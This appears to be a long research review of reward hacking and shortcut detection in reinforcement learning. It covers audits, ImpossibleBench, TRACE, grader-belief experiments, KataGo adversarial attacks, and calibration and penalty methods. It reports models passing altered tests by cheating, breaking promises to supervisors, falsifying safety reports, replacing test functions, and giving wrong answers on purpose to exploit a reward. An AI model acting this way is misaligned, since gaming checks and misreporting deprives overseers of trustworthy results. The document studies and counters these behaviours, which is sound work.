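Early stopping means saving each checkpoint and keeping the one with the best audited outcome, even if the reward was still rising. Shafayat and colleagues note that a small validation set with known answers is enough to locate the peak before a collapse. Smaller declines are harder to detect. When about half the outputs are correct, the difference between two audits of 400 outputs each has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a fall of less than 7 points can look like noise. Detecting a 3-point fall at two standard errors takes about 2,200 outputs per checkpoint.

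Some older theory supports stopping early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studied small simulated worlds. It represented a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, which can be pictured as a point in space. From that point, the proxy reward and the true reward each increase fastest in some direction, and θ is the angle between those directions.

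Training first moves the point straight towards higher proxy reward. When the point reaches the edge of the region that policies can reach, it has to move along that edge, and each further step gains less proxy reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the true reward cannot fall while the gain per unit of distance is at least sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training should stop once a step gains less than half of what a step of the same length straight towards higher proxy reward would gain.

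The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, and the stopping rule prevented the fall every time. But the rule also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to guard against every true reward within the angle θ, including many that would have kept rising. It also needs a correct upper limit on θ, and it requires measuring every action in every state, which is impractical for a language model. An audit estimates directly whether the outcome is falling, instead of inferring it from the proxy.

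### How an audit set wears out

A developer who picks the highest-scoring of many checkpoints will tend to overestimate how good it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints each answer correctly half the time, and each is audited on 400 independent outputs. Each score then has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the highest will be about 4.7 points too high on average. The developer should therefore measure the chosen checkpoint again on fresh questions.

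Auditing fresh outputs is not enough if the questions stay the same. Each time a developer changes a setting because of a bad audit, and keeps the change because the next audit looks better, the training recipe fits those questions a little more closely. The audit becomes another proxy reward, which the developer optimises by hand. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that measurements used for early stopping also come under optimisation pressure.

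One remedy is to divide the audit questions into a working set and a sealed set before training. The developer uses the working set at every checkpoint, regularly replacing part of it, and opens the sealed set only to judge the final model. If that model does clearly worse on the sealed set, and the two sets were equally hard to begin with, the working set is no longer a reliable test. Once the developer uses the sealed result to adjust the training, those questions become part of the working set, and the next decision needs a new sealed set.

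## How can one tell whether a finished model relies on a shortcut?

A held-out set of questions can't reveal a shortcut that works on every question in it. The CoinRun agent would have done well on any number of new levels, because the coin was at the right-hand end of all of them. Its habit of running right became apparent only when the researchers moved the coin.

Most tests for shortcuts in a finished model make a single change for which the intended method and the suspected shortcut predict different behaviour, then compare the model's accuracy and confidence before and after. For example, a tester can rename the trains in a logic puzzle, because a general rule still fits the renamed trains but a list of the original names doesn't. If accuracy falls but confidence doesn't, the model probably relies on a brittle shortcut and is just as sure of it where it fails. If both fall, the lower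 confidence at least gives users some warning.

### Comparing accuracy and confidence

Suppose each of a model's training problems had an ID number that happened to be its answer, and a tester suspects that the model learned to copy the ID. The tester prepares three versions of each of 200 new mathematics problems. In the first, the ID is the right answer, as in training. In the second, the tester rewords the whole problem but keeps the ID. The third is identical to the first except that the ID is a wrong answer.

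| Version | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Answers that match the ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| Reworded | 87% | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong ID | 35% | 92% | 58% |

With the wrong ID, accuracy falls by 55 points and confidence by only 1, so the model's overconfidence grows from 3 points to 57. Chance can't explain the fall in accuracy. If 112 of the 200 answers went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the standard error of the fall is √(112 + 2 − 110²/200) / 200, or about 3.7 points.

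An altered problem may simply be harder, for example because the new wording is clumsy, so a drop in accuracy doesn't always mean the model relies on a shortcut. The reworded version is a control for this. It changes far more of the text than the wrong ID does, yet it lowers accuracy by only 3 points.

A model that never learned the mathematics may also be wrong and sure of itself, but it would do badly on the original problems too, and its wrong answers would be scattered. Here, 116 of the 130 wrong answers are the number in the ID, as expected if the model is copying it. When a shortcut wouldn't lead to a particular wrong answer, the tester can give the same items to people, or to a model that never had the chance to learn the shortcut. If their accuracy falls just as much on the altered items, those items are harder.

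Some models state high confidence whatever the question, like the Llama model that seemed to answer "10 out of 10" every time. To check for this, the tester can add some plainly harder problems and see whether confidence drops on them. If it never drops, the tester can't use the 92 per cent in the last row to judge whether the model relies on this shortcut.

The 35 per cent may also understate the model's mathematical ability, since a wrong ID can make it miss an answer it would otherwise have found. Testing the model on a fourth version with no ID would measure this effect.

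### Tests that contradict the instructions

On an ordinary coding benchmark, a program that solves the task and one that cheats can both pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests so that only a program that cheats could pass. In the "one-off" version of a task, they altered the expected result of a single test, so that, for example, a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a copy that expected a different result. They told the models to follow the written instructions and not to modify the tests, so every pass counts as cheating and the ideal score is zero.

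This method only works if honest code fails the altered tests. A language model wrote the alterations, and some were faulty. For tasks from SWE-bench, which come from real software projects, Zhong and colleagues ran the benchmark's own correct solution and an empty one against the altered tests. They discarded any alteration that either solution passed, which removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off alterations and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. They couldn't run this check for LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithm problems, because it has no standard solutions.

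GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The SWE-bench agents also had more tools, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference. These rates are for a model from 2025 and don't describe current models.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under the loosest prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from more than 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The models may have cheated partly because the loosest prompt told them to pass all the tests, but both still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under a second prompt without that instruction.

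Letting the models end a SWE-bench task by flagging it for a person cut GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting version from 54 to 9 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A low cheating rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid cheating under another, and a tester should try several.

The benchmark measures what a model does when it can't pass honestly. The same model might solve the unaltered task properly, so the 76 per cent figure doesn't show how much of GPT-5's ordinary score came from cheating. The benchmark also doesn't record confidence, but a tester could ask each model how sure it is that its program follows the instructions. A model that passed and reported high confidence would be wrong, because a program that follows the instructions can't pass.

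Every pass is a known cheat, so the recorded attempts can also show how well reviewers spot cheating. Language models that read the attempts caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheats on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A model can also take a shortcut and then write reasoning that looks sound. TRACE, the method from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, keeps the question the same and varies how much reasoning the model can use. For mathematics, it cuts the reasoning off at several points, samples five answers at each, and averages their rewards. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of reasoning kept.

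These invented figures show how the score separates two models that do equally well with their full reasoning:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that solves the problem | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Model that copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.89 |

The method flags a response as cheating if its score is higher than the average score of the model before reinforcement learning.

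To test it, the researchers trained models on problems with deliberate flaws, including answers leaked through the ID number. They identified the cheating responses by swapping in a wrong ID, as in the worked example, and checking whether the model then failed. In one response, the model reached a wrong intermediate result, then appeared to correct the mistake and gave the leaked answer. Cutting the reasoning short showed that the model could have given that answer much earlier.

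For a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained on leaked mathematics answers, TRACE reached an F1 of almost 1.0, while a much larger model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. The two methods suit different leaks, however. The larger model did better when the leak was a sum that took several steps to work out, because the trained model then tended to write the steps down.

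A model can get a high TRACE score without cheating. On an easy question, it may know the answer at once and keep writing anyway. If reinforcement learning makes the model wordier in general, its scores rise on all questions. The researchers suggest measuring this effect on clean questions and adjusting the threshold, but they didn't test the adjustment. Multiple-choice questions are also a problem for TRACE, because a model can guess from the options without using its reasoning. TRACE can miss cheating if the starting model already cheated, because that raises the threshold.

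### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A shortcut can also be as general as reward-seeking, where a model does what it thinks its grader rewards. On most tasks, such a model would behave just like one that does what its developers intend, because graders usually reward intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believe about the grader. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collaborated on the study.

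The researchers gave the model a new belief about what the grader wanted by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if the belief were true. They didn't put the belief in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised it as a test. The documents never showed a model acting on the belief, so the model being trained had no such behaviour to imitate.

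One belief isn't enough. If a model starts using a coding style after learning that the grader likes it, the model may have inferred that users like it too. As Højmark and colleagues also point out, the training may simply have made that style more salient. They therefore trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader prefers style f and another party, such as the user, prefers the opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

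grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other party prefers f

If the first copy uses the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run in OpenAI's o3 family, without safety training. The beliefs concerned three harmless choices of Python style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The other parties were users and OpenAI's leadership, with an invented EU law as a control. This required training 36 separate copies of each checkpoint.

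The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, trended upward during training. The table gives the estimated probability, for each of the four main sets and for the average, that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
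| Tasks involving a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Tasks with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For pairs that didn't include the grader, the probabilities on the average ranged from 0.623 to 0.980, and the gaps moved much less. The trend is clear on average but not on every set of tasks. The probabilities also overstate the certainty, because they account for random variation among responses but not among training runs, and each copy came from a single run. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by 4 to 6 points, even though the repeats shared more than 80 per cent of their documents.

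The same method gave a more worrying result for honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then couldn't finish its task without it. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
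|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing didn't make it less honest. Its behaviour changed only when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, even though its leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint became more honest under both beliefs, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. On a second task, which tempted the model to falsify safety reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

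To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models trained towards known goals. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please graders favoured the grader over users by a gap of 81 points on short Python tasks. The result was less clear for a version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained to cheat on unit tests. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for the one based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5.

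The main alternative explanation is that later checkpoints are better at recalling the documents while they work, and they did mention the documents more often in their reasoning. When the researchers kept only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But on the ten added sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's responses, so the check is less conclusive than it seems from that probability alone.

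The evidence that the gap grows during training comes from one run in one family of models, and other runs could differ. A small gap also doesn't show that a model doesn't rely on a shortcut. The researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, so a small gap may only mean that the model didn't adopt the beliefs. And a model that hacks rewards out of narrow habit could cheat constantly and still show no gap.

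### KataGo's lost games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo is a free program that plays far better than any human, and it learned mostly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for its weaknesses by training a second program to beat a fixed version of it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The second program could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and it learned only from its own moves.

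The first opponent got KataGo to end games too early, and a simple extra rule prevented this. The researchers then trained another opponent against the patched program, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This opponent won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo, which examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to outplay the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

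This opponent loses to human amateurs, so its wins over KataGo reveal more than the ordinary limits a better player would expose. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that people can easily learn to see. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time.

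KataGo's network also estimates its chance of winning, so we can compare its confidence with its results. In the games it lost this way, the estimate typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The opponent's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme. Searching further ahead helped KataGo judge the decisive positions, but it remained vulnerable.

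As in CoinRun, the reward was correct, since KataGo trained on whether it won, but it hadn't learned to judge these rings from its ordinary games. Professionals and enthusiasts had studied KataGo for years after its 2019 release, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. KataGo's excellent record in ordinary play was therefore poor evidence that it would play well in other situations.

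### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning. It won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023, even when that version searched only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

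Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger repairs. In the first, KataGo's developer had kept adding positions to its training, including some from newly discovered attacks. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest opponent, and then a new opponent trained against the repaired KataGo. In the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer instead of the usual kind of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual kind might learn a local way of judging whether stones are safe, which fails on large groups.

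| Repair | Positions examined per move | Win rate of an opponent trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four opponents in the table still won by capturing rings. The repairs did help against the earlier opponents, which won only a few per cent of their games against KataGo after nine rounds. The repairs also made new attacks harder. Another opponent, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on the nine-round version, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096.

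The transformer lost too, so the original kind of network was probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct a misjudgement they all share. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still remove the weakness. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

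## Which changes to the reward or the training keep confidence tied to results?

KataGo's reward was correct, so its developers could only change what it trained on. With language models, the reward is often part of the problem. A right-or-wrong reward gives a lucky guess as much credit as a careful answer and doesn't penalize the policy for sounding certain. One fix is to have the model state its confidence with each answer, and to base the reward on both that confidence and whether the answer is correct.

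### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues do this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

z − (c − z)²

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer stated with 90 per cent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer stated with 10 per cent confidence loses only 0.01.

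If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when c equals p, so the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, if the stated confidence matches the true chance, an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 40 per cent chance earns 0.16. Claiming 90 per cent confidence in the first answer lowers its average reward to 0.27.

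The reward needs the correctness term. With −(c − z)² alone, an answer with honest confidence earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 for the 60 per cent answer. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, the highest possible score.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the paragraphs containing the evidence from two-thirds of the questions. The table compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

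| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR, prompted to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| RLCR, without written analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |

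Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The separate confidence model did nearly as well, but it requires running a second model of the same size. Dropping RLCR's written analysis cut the average reply on HotpotQA from 249 tokens to 113 and kept most of the benefit.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When the RLCR model gave several incompatible answers to such a question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100 per cent. But weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence made majority voting more accurate.

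### Confidence rewards that favour wrong answers

Small changes to the reward formula can reward wrong answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking*. They write the reward as f(c) for a right answer given with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one, and work out which pairs of functions prevent it.

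The average reward must be highest when the model states its true chance of being right, p, as it is in RLCR. If a right answer stated with confidence c earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), an honest answer earns p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) on average. This average must also never fall as p rises. Its slope is f(p) − g(p), so a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. In RLCR the difference is 2c, which is never negative.

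If a developer doubles the Brier penalty, a right answer earns 4c − 1 more than a wrong answer given with the same confidence c, and this difference is negative when c is below 25 per cent. A model that has probability p of being right, and honestly reports p as its confidence, earns 2p² − p on average. This is less than zero whenever p is below 50 per cent, so on hard questions the model does better by giving a wrong answer on purpose with zero confidence, which earns zero. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier term, the same is true up to about 65 per cent.

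Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with these rewards. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can itself cause overconfidence. On their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, accuracy was:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with a doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
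| Correctness plus a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some replies were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. A user may prefer that to a guess, but the model also stopped answering questions that it could have got right.

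The theory doesn't predict every result, and training can go badly even when the reward formula gives the right incentive. The doubled penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, Big-Math, but reduced it to almost zero on another, DeepMath. A different reward that meets all the conditions still cut accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53 to 33 per cent.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, under which a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds t. If t varies at random with density 2(1 − t), and the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, its average score is exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for users with many different tolerances for error, whereas a fixed penalty of nine points suits only users who want answers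 given with more than 90 per cent confidence.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR gives one reward to the whole reply, so GRPO can reinforce bad reasoning because the confidence stated after it was suitably low. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question are wrong, seven with 90 per cent confidence and one with 10 per cent. The low-confidence rollout scores −0.01 and the others −0.81, so the low-confidence rollout has an advantage of +2.65. Training then makes every token in that rollout more likely, including the tokens of its mistaken reasoning.

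Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict more fundamentally. They assume that a model tends to be more confident in right replies than in wrong ones, and prove that if the model is overconfident, the update that raises accuracy and the one that improves calibration point in opposing directions. For example, a policy might give a right reply with 95 per cent confidence half the time and a wrong reply with 85 per cent confidence the other half. Its average confidence is 90 per cent, but its accuracy is only 50 per cent. Producing the right reply more often raises average confidence, which is already too high, while producing the wrong reply more often lowers it.

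But the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target when calculating the calibration update. In the example, if the right reply's share rises to 60 per cent, average confidence rises by 1 point and accuracy by 10, so overconfidence shrinks from 40 points to 31. The proposition therefore doesn't show that the two goals must conflict, though a shared reward can still interfere with learning, as it does in the case of eight wrong rollouts.

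The DCPO method calculates two advantages for each reply and applies one to the reasoning and answer and the other to the confidence. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, as usual. The confidence loses reward in proportion to its distance from a target, which is a weighted average of the group's accuracy and the answer's own score. If two of eight rollouts are right and the weights are equal, the target is 62.5 per cent for the right answers and 12.5 per cent for the wrong ones.

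The mixing makes the training signal less noisy, but Tan and colleagues point out that this reward doesn't always favour honest confidence. If the model can't tell which of its rollouts are right, its true chance in this example is 25 per cent. But the reward is highest when it states 12.5 per cent, because three-quarters of the targets equal 12.5 per cent and the penalty grows with the distance from the target, not the squared distance. With six of eight right, the reward would be highest at 87.5 per cent, although the true chance would be 75 per cent.

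Three groups have compared the methods after training Qwen3-8B on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and Fan and colleagues tested both methods as baselines for their own. Each group averaged over a different mixture of mathematics tests:

| Study | Measure | Correctness reward only | RLCR | DCPO |
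|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| | Calibration error | 0.372 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| | Calibration error | 0.315 | 0.145 | 0.122 |
| Fan and colleagues | Accuracy | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| | Calibration error | 0.199 | 0.159 | 0.217 |

RLCR improved calibration in all three studies, but their results differ on whether it lowers accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' results, when both models had to state their confidence, RLCR was less accurate on average than ordinary GRPO but more accurate on three of the five tests. Its lower average comes from the two AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each.

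DCPO's advantage is also less consistent than it appears in Ma and colleagues' results. Their best evidence for separate rewards comes from removing the separation and keeping the rest of the method. Accuracy fell from 60.8 to 57.3 per cent, and calibration error doubled from 0.128 to 0.258.

### Models that state only a few numbers

A confidence reward can act only on numbers the model states. Wang and colleagues sampled replies from three open models before reinforcement learning and found confidence below 50 per cent in fewer than one reply in twenty, even though many answers were wrong. If a model says "40 per cent" once in a hundred replies, 92 per cent of groups of eight rollouts won't contain that number, so training can rarely reinforce it.

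After RLCR training, the model's confidence still did not closely follow its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

Wang and colleagues therefore add supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the reply's own result. They then select equal numbers of replies for each target value. The model learns to state the target confidence after both right and wrong answers, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only from right ones.

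Starting RLCR from this model lowered calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight other question sets. Accuracy rose by about 2 points on each. The extra stage also improved calibration with the four other confidence-training methods tested, though the error on unfamiliar questions stayed above 0.17 in every case.

Another option is to calculate the confidence from token probabilities instead of sampling it as text. Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, compares the probabilities the model gives to two special tokens at a reserved position after its answer. If one token gets 3 per cent and the other 1 per cent, the confidence is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 per cent. The confidence can take any value from 0 to 100 per cent, and training can adjust it directly instead of relying on the model to sample a better one.

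On mathematics, 98.6 per cent of the more confident half of CREDO's answers were correct, compared with 95.2 per cent for RLCR and 95.8 per cent for DCPO. CREDO also had 372 usable confidence thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR. A developer needs such fine distinctions to pick out the least certain tenth of answers and send them to a person.

Part of this benefit is available without retraining. Fan and colleagues took models that state confidence as digits and averaged all the digits they might have written, weighting each by its probability. For the model trained only on correctness, this raised AUROC in mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864. The model's probabilities evidently contained information about its errors that was missing from the sampled numbers.

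### What calibration cannot repair

All these methods train confidence on the verifier's marks. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers are right and pass the verifier, 30 per cent are wrong but pass anyway, and the remaining 10 per cent fail. If the model can't tell these cases apart, RLCR trains it to state 90 per cent confidence. Its calibration error is then zero when measured against the verifier's marks, but 0.30 when measured against whether the answers are right. Tan and colleagues list this among their limitations, warning that marking errors may carry over into the model's confidence.

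The result is worse if the model can recognise its shortcuts. A check that accepts lists will always pass a list of the right labels, so the confidence reward trains the model to be almost certain whenever it gives such a list.

Rewarding calibration can also increase a shortcut's advantage. In the earlier example of two coding strategies, the sound method passed 80 per cent of the time and the shortcut 95. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the shortcut's average reward is 0.15 higher. Under RLCR, if the model's stated confidence matches these pass rates, the average rewards are 0.80² = 0.64 and 0.95² ≈ 0.90, so the difference grows to 0.26.

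The next table shows how different repairs would affect the model that gets 60 per cent of its answers right, before further training changes those answers.

| Repair | Outputs that earn the reward | Confidence the reward favours | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with the original verifier | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| RLCR with confidence scored against an audit | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| RLCR with a verifier that catches two-thirds of the false passes | 70% | 70% | 60% |

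Scoring confidence against an audit would bring the model's confidence in line with how often it is right, but the original verifier would still reward the answers, so training would keep favouring the shortcut. A better verifier removes most of the reward for wrong answers as well as most of the excess confidence.

### Changing the check or the environment

The most direct fix is to stop rewarding the shortcut, as Helff and colleagues did by checking answers to logic puzzles with the names changed. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* groups such fixes into improving the reward, limiting what the model can do, and removing bad tasks. For instance, preventing an agent from editing its tests removes that shortcut whether or not anyone can detect its use.

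Combining checks helps only if they make different mistakes. In the example, the verifier passes 30 of every 40 wrong answers. If a second check has the same error rate but errs independently, an average of 22.5 of the 40 will pass both. If it makes the same mistakes, all 30 will still pass. Even with independent checks, training will favour any kind of wrong answer that gets past both.

*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* also recommends making high-quality evaluations of reward hacking cheaper, so that developers can find and patch flaws in environments. It recommends this over using the evaluations as a training signal, which may be fragile.

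Some methods reduce reward hacking without a better check or a detector. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a KL penalty on the model's predictions of the prompt but leaves its replies free to change. The penalty is meant to keep training from altering how the model represents the task. Across three tasks, it kept hacking below 3 per cent, compared with up to 100 per cent under ordinary training, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The result is promising, but the penalty can't help when the model's original understanding of the task already leads it to a shortcut.

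### Penalising or discarding detected shortcuts

If developers can't close a loophole, they can look for rollouts that use it. They can then apply a *penalty*, which subtracts reward from flagged rollouts, or use *screening*, which drops them from the update so that they push the policy neither toward the loophole nor away from it.

*Steering RL Training* (2025), by Aria Wong, compares the two on medium and hard programming problems. The prompt named the function that ran a program's tests but didn't mention that the program could replace it. Before training, Qwen3-4B used or tried to use this loophole in 0.09 per cent of its replies. After ordinary GRPO, 79 per cent of its replies passed only the tests it had written itself.

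Wong tried five detectors and ran each combination of detector and intervention three times. One detector was always right, and two were copies of it with accuracy lowered to 90 and 70 per cent. The others were a probe that read the model's activations and a language model that judged the code. With the perfect detector, hacking stayed at about zero under penalties and at 0.9 per cent under screening. Both interventions produced models that were better at programming than those trained without the loophole, which Wong couldn't fully explain.

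Hacking, as measured by all five detectors together, rose above 20 per cent in four of the screening runs but only one of the penalty runs. Screening never directly discourages a shortcut. It also left in correct programs that replaced the test function unnecessarily, so replacing it was still rewarded and became more common.

Penalties did more harm when the detector wrongly flagged honest work. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 per cent more problems. The language-model judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85 to 95 per cent of hacks. Using it for penalties still gave some protection but clearly reduced programming ability. When it was used for screening, two of the three runs ended in hacking.

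The size of the penalty matters too. In Wong's setup, a correctly formatted program earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests added 3. The penalty took those 3 points away. With a detector that catches 90 per cent of hacks, a hack earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A hack still earns more on average than the 0.5 points for an honest program that fails, so the model still gains by hacking when honest success is rare. This happened in one run. To remove the advantage, the penalty must exceed 3 points divided by the share of hacks caught, which is 3.3 points here and 4.3 if the detector catches only 70 per cent. A larger penalty also takes more points from honest programs flagged by mistake.

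Wong also tried *inoculation prompting*, in which an instruction encourages the model to exploit loopholes during training and is then removed. This is meant to make the model associate the behaviour with the instruction. The protection was modest and varied greatly between runs, and the most protective prompt lowered programming performance the most.

The project's computing and judge model cost $7,909 in total, according to its Manifund funding page, *Mitigating Reward Hacking through RL Training Interventions*, which is inexpensive by the standards of AI research. A developer training a large model would also have to run the detector on every rollout. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* extends the comparison to medical conversations in which the reward partly favours flattery. A hack is harder to define there than when a model replaces a test function.

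### Scaling down the reward

Wu and Tang use a graded score instead of a yes-or-no detector. Their method, Advantage Modification, measures how strongly each rollout activates the internal direction they associate with shortcuts. It standardises this score to a value s, which is positive for rollouts above the group's average, and multiplies the reward of those rollouts by

1 − α / (1 + e^−s)

In their setup, a successful hack was worth 3.5 points, and an honest program that compiled but failed was worth 0.5. With α = 1 and s = 1, the hack still earns 0.94 points, more than the honest failure. With α = 2, it scores −1.62. This fits their finding that Phi-4-mini, the larger of their two models, still hacked 84.0 per cent of the time with α = 1 but 24.9 per cent with α = 2.

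| Training with the loophole open | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Blocking the direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
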